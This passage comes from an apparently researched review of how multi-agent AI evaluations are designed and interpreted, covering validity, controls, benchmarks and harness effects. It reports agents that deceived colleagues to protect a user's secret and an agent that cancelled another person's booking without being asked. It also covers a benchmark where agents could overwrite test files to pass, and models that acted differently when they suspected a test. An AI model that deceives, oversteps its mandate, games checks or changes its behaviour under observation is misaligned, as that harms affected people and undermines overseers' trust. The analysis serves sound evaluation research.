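This is less impressive than it sounds because the team failed 43 of the 51 tasks at that level by the same standard, so flagging tasks at random would have given a precision of 84%. At the fullest level, the detector flagged 23 tasks, of which the team failed only 10. That is a precision of 43%, against 35% for random flags. The detector does better than chance at both levels, but many of the conflicts it finds at the fullest level do little harm, and a conflict in a failed task may not have caused the failure.

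A more direct control is to test each agent's work separately before combining it. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, ran the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the two together, and counted only the failures that appeared only in the combination. In their first version, they ran each change against its own tests but ran the combined code against both sets, so a change that broke one of the other agent's tests by itself looked like a clash between the two.

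After the correction, only one of 834 runs showed a clash. These runs used pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework, that had already passed human review, so clashes were likely to be rare. Xia and colleagues also built tasks to cause clashes, in which one agent had to alter a function that the other agent's code used, and 105 of 108 runs on those tasks failed.

Half a class can't run alone if it needs methods from the other half. ClassEval includes a correct solution for every task, so an experimenter could complete each agent's half with the missing methods from that solution and run the tests. If the list agent's half fails this test, the dictionary agent's code didn't cause the failure. If each half passes with the correct methods but the two fail when combined, the failure comes from a conflict between them.

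### A merging agent that may have started again

In another experiment, a third agent received the two incompatible halves and had to produce one working class. Chacón Sartori varied whether this merging agent had the full description or only names and parameters, and whether it had the detector's report of the conflicts. Over 53 tasks, the resulting classes passed these shares of their tests:

| Description for the merging agent | Without conflict report | With conflict report |
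|---|---|---|
| Names and parameters only | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Full | 88.9% | 82.3% |

A single agent with the full description scored 88.3%, so a merging agent with the same description did as well as if there had been no conflict. Chacón Sartori concludes that the full description is enough for recovery and that conflict reports add nothing, or even do slight harm.

An agent that ignored both halves and wrote the class from the description would produce much the same numbers. With the full description, it should score about as well as a single agent, and the two scores are very close (88.9% and 88.3%). With only names and parameters, it should also score about as well as a single agent given the same information, and 52.7% is close to the 55.8% in the main experiment. If the agent did ignore the halves, the merging experiment would mostly confirm that a better description helps an agent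 write a class, and using one agent instead of a team would be cheaper.

Chacón Sartori comes close to this reading when explaining why the conflict report lowered the score. The report may have led the agent to make small local fixes instead of the "holistic redesign" that the full description makes possible. A redesign may be the right response to two incompatible drafts, but it is weak evidence that the agent repaired anything.

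Counting how much of the drafts survives in the merged classes would help show whether the merging agent kept the team's work. Mediratta and colleagues made a similar count for agents that took turns on the same code. When the requests complemented each other, 95% of the first agent's added lines survived the second agent's turn, compared with 79% when both requests required changes to the same code. They classed 23% of the hand-offs in the latter group as overwrites. The first agent's request was met in 37% of runs with an overwrite and in 73% of the others.

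The evidence on conflict reports is also weaker than the averages make it look. Without the full description, the average was 52.7% whether or not the merging agent received the report, but on AssessmentSystem the agent passed 14 of 31 tests without the report and only 2 with it. Scores on other tasks must have risen to offset that drop. The report may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, or the results may vary a lot between runs.

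### Why the same merge scored 0% and 25%

The merging experiment includes a lower baseline, in which a program joins the two halves without any repair, and this scored 0.0%. In the main experiment, teams with the least detailed description, the same preferences and an automatic merge scored 24.6%.

A score of zero means that no test passed in any of the 53 tasks. A clash between lists and dictionaries can't easily explain that, because some methods, such as simple calculations, don't use a stored collection. These and similar methods would account for part of the 24.6% in the main experiment.

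The printed output for AssessmentSystem suggests a more ordinary cause. The software probably failed to give the two agents the class's name and parameters. Both agents called their class "Unknown", a name they are unlikely to have invented independently. The agent that had to write "add_student" gave it two parameters, a student number and a name, although the description lists a name, a grade and a major subject.

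The tests require a class called AssessmentSystem. Unless the software renamed the class before testing, every test would fail, whatever data structure the agents had chosen. Even with the right name, a test that adds a student by name, grade and subject would crash. Chacón Sartori attributes the score of 0 out of 31 on this task to the clash between a list and a dictionary, but the code would have failed even without that clash.

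One example doesn't prove that the same thing happened in the other 52 tasks, but the number of conflicts suggests that the drafts differed from those in the main experiment. The detector found 79 data-type conflicts in the 53 tasks, compared with 53 conflicts in the 51 tasks of the main experiment at the barest level.

If the drafts did lack the right names and parameters, the merging agent had to rewrite much of the code before it could deal with any conflict. The rise from 0% to 88.9% would then greatly overstate how much damage from poor coordination an agent can undo. The main experiment doesn't appear to have this fault, since a quarter of its tests passed even at the barest level.

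### Conditions that would decide the matter

A few additional conditions would separate the explanations. In all of them, every agent should run at the same temperature.

| Open question | Condition to add | Result that would support Chacón Sartori |
|---|---|---|
| Does the preference alone do the damage? | A single agent told to use lists, and another told to use dictionaries | Both score about as well as the neutral single agent |
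| Does independent work cause a gap by itself? | A team without preferences | The team still scores about 16 points below the single agent when everyone sees the constructor |
| Do the preferences have to be opposed? | A team in which both agents prefer dictionaries | It does better than the mixed team on classes whose tests expect dictionaries |
| Do the halves clash, or is one simply wrong? | Each half completed with methods from the correct solution | Both halves pass separately and fail together |
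| Does the merging agent use the drafts? | The full description with drafts of an unrelated class | The score falls well below 89% |

The single agents with a preference matter most. If an agent told to use lists fails as often on its own as the team does, the 15.7 points measure the effect of contradictory instructions, and the word "coordination" is misleading.

The experiment is cheap to run. The single Sonnet run cost $4.83, and the three Haiku runs cost $4.38 altogether. The number of tasks limits precision more than money does, because more runs of the same 51 tasks would do little to reduce the gap's standard error of 4 to 6 points. If the gap varied as much across the 300 classes in *ClassEval-Pro*, its standard error would be about 1.6 to 2.5 points.

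Those classes would also reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answer. ClassEval has been public since 2023, so a model given a class's method names may reproduce the way the original stores its data. This would help a single agent or a merging agent more than an agent told to use a different structure, so it could widen the gap even if coordination did not fail. The code behind *ClassEval-Pro* dates from 2025 or later. Most of Sonnet 4's training data is older than that, but newer models may have been trained on the code.

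## What the results can and cannot show

In the coding experiment, the team scored about 30 points below the single agent, but several differences between them could have produced the gap. Any result from an artificial team task raises the same doubt about cause, and two others:

1. Did the intended change cause the difference? (causal or internal validity)
2. Does the score measure coordination, or something else such as reading skill? (construct validity)
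3. Does the finding hold with other models, software and tasks? (external validity)

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds statistical validity, which depends on repeated runs and enough scenarios.

### Checking that a change did its job

Replacing "at most $600" with "a reasonable budget" makes the lunch order ambiguous, but it also changes the length of the text, makes the task harder because the agents have to look for clues such as earlier orders, and may change the number of acceptable answers. Suppose the caterers offer ten menus, four of which cost $600 or less. An agent that picks at random passes 40% of the time. If the experimenter counts anything up to $700 as reasonable and seven menus qualify, the same agent passes 70% of the time, so the score could rise even though the agents have less information.

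A manipulation check tests whether a deliberate change had the intended effect. For a blurred instruction, the experimenter can use these:

- **Readers:** people who see the blurred text should disagree about its meaning more often than people who see the original.
- **Harmless rewording:** a new text of similar length that keeps every fact should leave the score unchanged.
- **Restoring the fact:** putting the figure somewhere else, such as a note in a shared folder, should bring the score back to its original level.

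A change can also affect agents' behavior for a reason the experimenter did not anticipate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that begins "Everyone agrees with X". A model may then agree too, but this need not involve anything like the social pressure that psychologists study in people. Similarly, an agent told to insist on the cheapest caterer may bargain hard because the prompt resembles a negotiation exercise.

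The best way to check a causal explanation is often to remove the supposed cause. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which personal agents divide work on behalf of employees. Private messages reveal that one employee, Alice, wants to avoid her colleague Bob. In one experiment, another colleague asks Alice for a meeting at 4pm, and Bob then proposes the same hour for the first meeting of a joint task. With GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, Alice's agent refused the task in at least 6 of 10 runs, citing the 4pm appointment as fixed. In a control without the wish to avoid Bob, Alice's agent usually asked the other colleague to move the 4pm meeting. The appointment was therefore an excuse, which the agents used because Alice wanted to avoid Bob.

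In the same study, adding "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the prompt barely changed the number of agents that made false claims, which was 30 of 100 with the instruction and 28 without it. Anyone who had labelled this the "honest" condition without checking whether the instruction worked would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Scores with no room to move

When constraints were missing in AM-Bench, no run succeeded, so the success rate could not rank the systems or fall any further. The agents still behaved differently. Compared with the complete version, the two GPT models completed about 6 or 7 points more of the tasks, and the two DeepSeek models about 6 or 7 points fewer.

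Systems are also hard to compare when they all score near the maximum. In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) compared nine systems on a research task, and all scored between 92% and 100%. A pilot before the main experiment can show whether scores have room to rise and fall.

An agent that does nothing may still score well above zero on a benchmark. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. On these tasks, the agent passes if the database stays the same. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running GPT-4o passed 35%.

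In scenarios with conflicting goals, a team can score well by doing nothing, because the right behaviour is sometimes to hold back. For example, if each agent can add a dessert for its own user to an order with a shared limit, a team that never orders anything stays within that limit. Running one team that does nothing and another that acts at random would show how much of a score requires no skill.

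### Coordination or something else

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. With a team of 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are somewhat rough, because two reviewers who read the same article often disagreed (average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52). The review covers articles only through 2024, so it predates most of the work on agent teams with vague instructions.

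It recommends measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon" by testing the other necessary skills separately. In the lunch-order task, each agent should first show that it can read a menu, use the ordering tool and write in the required format. If an agent can't place an order alone, its team's failure is weak evidence of poor coordination.

Correlations between tests can also help show what a task measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard criteria. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Suppose ten models each attempt a calendar task and a maze task, both alone and as a team of agents running the same model. If both tasks measure coordination, models whose team scores are only slightly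 below their solo scores on the calendar task should show a similarly small drop on the maze task. If the teams' calendar scores simply follow the models' solo scores, the calendar task mostly measures skill with calendars.

The same word can also mean different things in two benchmarks. Meiklejohn gives the example of ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which teams of agents write software. ChatDev's paper reports that 88% of programs were executable and MetaGPT's paper reports 41%, but the benchmarks and criteria differ, so the figures can't show which system is better.

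Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks covers tasks, outcome checks and reporting. A task is valid if every agent with the ability being tested can solve it and no other agent can. An outcome check is valid if it passes all successful runs and no others. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven in their outcome checks and all ten in their reporting.

Some of these flaws had large effects. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points.

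By the checklist's standard, a team task that one member can finish alone is not a valid test of coordination, even if its outcome check is perfect.

Unusual prompts may also explain a score. The instructions to use lists or dictionaries may have produced part of the gap in the coding experiment. In their main experiment, Taraz and colleagues prompted agents not to pass the decision to anyone else, and the agent that chaired the discussion kept asking for "the actual obstacle". The rate of misleading answers therefore applies to a situation in which agents were not allowed to do the usual thing and ask the employee.

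### Rankings that change with the harness

The AM-Bench experiment is well suited to testing whether a ranking holds elsewhere, because Huang and colleagues ran every model in every harness. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions. On the six unclear versions they came fourth and last:

| Model | Average success | At least one success in three runs | Success in all three runs |
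|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.8% | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 23.7% | 36.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.5% | 32.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 23.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.6% | 21.0% | 7.1% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked last when the instructions were complete but first when the goal was missing. The ranking also depends on the measure, since GLM-5.3 was the most reliable over three runs but DeepSeek V4 Flash had a higher average success rate. With only 48 tasks, a one-point lead may be due to chance, but the fall of the two GPT models is harder to attribute to chance.

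The best harness depended on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on the unclear versions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points. A study using only one of these harnesses could have reached a different conclusion about the two models.

The decision not to answer the agents' questions affected the ranking. NullClaw, whose agents asked for clarification most often, had an average success rate 2.3 points below that of the Codex harness. Huang and colleagues estimate that NullClaw would have been 6.4 points ahead if the agents had received answers.

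Emde and colleagues made a similar comparison with tasks for several agents. They built the same agent designs in three frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and ran each design with three models of similar price. Averaged over six kinds of task, the difference between the best and worst score was 14.2 points when only the model changed and 12.4 points when only the framework changed.

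The traces explain one of the larger differences in score. The smolagents framework forces a tool call at every step, which led GPT-5-mini to keep asking the user questions. After five questions, the system returned the error "max turns reached", and the model repeated the failing call up to 23 times. The other combinations of framework and model did not show this behaviour. A reader who saw only the score might have blamed poor coordination by the model.

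The two averages don't show that frameworks generally matter as much as models. Emde and colleagues chose models of similar ability, and a mix of strong and weak models would have produced larger differences between models. Chance also adds to both averages, because the best and worst of three scores differ even when the systems are equally good. If each score had a standard error of 4 points, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 7 points.

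Results with single agents support the same conclusion. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one harness setting lowered GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench from 67% to 40%, though the difference was only 4 tasks out of 15. *OmniStepBench* (2026) tested 42 models and found that their ranking depended on the kind of work. It warns against treating its results as a universal ranking.

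### A safety gap with no clear trend

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used five Claude models to test whether the weaknesses of teams disappear as models improve. They compared a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, with a single agent doing the same job alone. Each job had a safety goal and a business goal, and no program could fully meet both.

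In the first task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the second, they wrote a program that recommends news articles, many of which are popular misinformation. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, in percentage points:

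| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | between −12 and −17 |
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Srinivasan and colleagues find no clear trend between a model's capability and the safety of its teams, and they point out that a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models. Someone who had run only the sepsis task might have concluded that better models make less safe teams, while the news task alone might have led them to the opposite conclusion.

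These scores reflect a choice between goals as well as the quality of the work. The sepsis test has 100 patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting the first goal requires catching 27 cases, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to $1,000 could treat only 14 patients and so catch at most half of the cases. Mythos Preview's teams scored 59 points below the single agent, so on average they caught at most 41% of cases. A team that coordinated well but put the cost limit first could score that low.

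Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard. This is easy to accept for sepsis, where the instructions say that a missed case is fatal, but in other tasks the single agent may not balance the goals correctly.

They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. As evidence, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label whether any agent in a sepsis run tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

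That adjustment probably overstates how much of the gap the behaviours explain. The labelling model saw the final result of each run before it labelled the agents' behaviour, so a poor result may have made it less likely to find an attempted fix. It had to quote evidence for every label, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Most of the reduction in the gap also came from adding attempts to fix the program to the adjustment, and a successful attempt raises the safety score almost by definition. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

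The changes to the teams are stronger evidence because the researchers decided which teams received them. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Adding a safety document from the manager increased the gain to 32 points. A team might have improved only because its prompts now mentioned safety, so the experiment also included a single agent whose prompt stressed safety. Teams with both changes did about as well on the sepsis task as single agents with or without the safety prompt.

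A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, repeated part of an earlier study. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The new experiment confirmed the gap between teams and single agents in consulting with Opus 4.1, the model used in the earlier test, and found some gaps with Opus 4.7. The gaps were smaller with the other three models.

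Such figures also go out of date quickly. When Srinivasan and colleagues published results for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in November 2026, Taraz and colleagues were already reporting on Claude Opus 5, and *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for robot control, included Claude Fable 5.2. Repeating an old experiment may be impossible. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the original τ-bench study, but it was unavailable after October 2025. Including an open-weight model, which anyone can keep and run again, gives later researchers a fixed point of comparison.

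### Simulated users and real ones

Seshadri and colleagues tested how well a language model stands in for a human user by having people play the user in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. They had first run every task five times with a simulated user, then chosen three tasks for each number of successes from 0 to 5.

The agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with people in the United States, but the two rates differed much more at individual levels of task difficulty. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. The average difference across the six difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

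Some of that difference may come from how the researchers chose the tasks, because a few tasks may be in the "never" group only through bad luck five times in a row. New runs with simulated users on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the difference remains.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among real users in the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. If each person in a team task has their own agent, such differences could make an agent look like a poor negotiator when it actually had trouble understanding its user.

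Automatic scores may differ from people's judgement even when simulated users converse realistically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes this problem from that of simulated users behaving differently from people.

There is less evidence of this kind for teams of agents. *SynAE* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly used non-agent tasks to test whether synthetic benchmarks are realistic and preserve model rankings. Real interaction between agents is also new, and Anthropic writes that it has "a lot of uncertainty" about what such interaction will look like at scale.

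### Invented motives, short tasks and identical teammates

In the main experiment in *Trilemma*, two data scientists, Alice and Carol, want to avoid Bob after repeated harassment, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents must keep this private while other agents press them for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims and another 66 gave a true but misleading reason. These rates come from one scenario that the researchers wrote, and they explicitly do not claim that the rates apply elsewhere.

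A small change in the scenario altered the comparison between models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 of 20 agents made no deceptive statement in the main experiment, but in the excuse experiment the agent used the ready-made 4pm excuse in 8 of 10 runs. Every agent running Kimi K3 was deceptive in the main experiment, yet that model rarely used the excuse. The excuse experiment also had stricter confidentiality rules, which may explain part of the change. A model's rate in one experiment is a poor guide to its rate in the other.

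The motive is invented, but conflicts of this general kind do occur. Taraz and colleagues cite a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent cancelled another member's reservation without being asked to. A single case can't show how often such conflicts occur.

Short tasks leave out what happens afterwards. The agents in *Trilemma* had from 09:30 to 10:00, in simulated time, to divide the work, and AM-Bench stopped every run after 300 seconds. Real colleagues meet again, so a false excuse may be discovered and make later cooperation harder. An evaluation that ends with the first agreement can't measure this effect. Longer tasks might also give agents time to correct a misunderstanding, so it is hard to say in which direction short tasks distort the results.

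Taraz et al. and Srinivasan et al. both gave every agent in a run the same model. This is realistic for a company that deploys its own team of agents, but less so for agents that represent different people. Copies of one model may agree more easily than different models, so experimenters who want to draw conclusions about personal agents should include some teams that mix models.

### Agents that suspect a test

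An agent that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. *SayDo* examined the visible reasoning of models that received hazardous requests to control a robot. The model seemed to suspect it was being evaluated in 19% of episodes with a single reply and 6% of those with continuous control. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes with apparent suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also had a lower share of unsafe episodes when they seemed to suspect an evaluation.

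This doesn't prove that suspicion made the models more careful. The most obviously dangerous requests may have been easier to recognise as tests and also easier to refuse. Suspicion can also have the opposite effect. In one episode, the model reasoned that it might be in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid. In *Trilemma*, some models often suspected a test, but this did not suppress deception.

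*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses two measures of test recognition. The first is how often models mention a test without being prompted. The second is how well they distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use. The real-use records come from the institute's own staff working with the programming agent Claude Code. The second measure can show that a model is able to recognise tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention them. Some recognition may be unavoidable, because a request with very high stakes is a sign that the situation is artificial.

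Experimenters can apply both measures to teams. They could also check whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test, by running the same scenario with and without an obvious clue, such as placeholder names for the company and its staff. If the clue changes how often agents share information or ask questions, the original score may not predict how they behave in real use.

### What artificial tasks are good for

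One well-controlled artificial scenario can establish that a mechanism exists. *Trilemma* shows that agents can mislead colleagues without being told to, and the control condition, which removes the motive, helps to explain why. The real gym incident is less informative about causes because nobody can rerun it with one detail changed.

An artificial task can also show the direction of an effect, especially when the effect appears with many models. As confidentiality instructions became stronger, the share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob fell from 71% to 29% and then to 1%, and it fell for all seven open-weight models. Similar instructions would be unlikely to make real agents reveal such a secret more often, though the rate in a real office may be far from 1%.

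The same instructions were much less effective for another private fact from the same conversation, that Alice was unprepared for one of the tasks. Without an instruction, 25% of agents revealed it, compared with 12% with the medium instruction and 16% with the strongest. Even an effect whose direction is reliable may therefore apply only to a narrow kind of case.

An effect can also reverse direction between settings. A team lead helped agents share a token budget but made the hardest software release worse. An effect is likely to keep its direction in a new setting if the same mechanism operates there and no stronger effect opposes it. Testing it in several scenarios is the best way to find out how widely its direction holds.

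A negative result is harder to generalise than a positive one. If agents in a half-hour task never deceive each other, they may be honest, or the task may have given them no reason to lie. Before concluding that the agents are honest, the experimenter has to show that the scenario can produce deception, for example by adding a strong motive to lie and checking whether agents then do so.

### Claims and the evidence they need

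| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity lowered the score on these scenarios | Clear and ambiguous versions that differ in nothing else, a harmless rewording, and repeated runs |
| Ambiguity harms teams more than single agents | Both versions for both arrangements, with all four scores away from the floor and ceiling |
| The team failed because it coordinated badly | Each agent can do its own part, and a single agent with all the information can do the whole task |
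| Conflicting goals caused the behaviour | The same scenario, facts and prompts without the conflict |
| One model handles vague instructions better than another | Several harnesses, several kinds of vagueness, and the same policy on answering questions |
| A remedy improves coordination | The same extra instructions for the single-agent baseline, and tests in more than one environment |
| The problem grows or shrinks as models improve | Several generations of models on several different tasks |
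| Agents can behave this way | One controlled scenario in which they do so repeatedly |
| Agents behave this way in a given share of real cases | A representative sample of real use, with people checking the scores |
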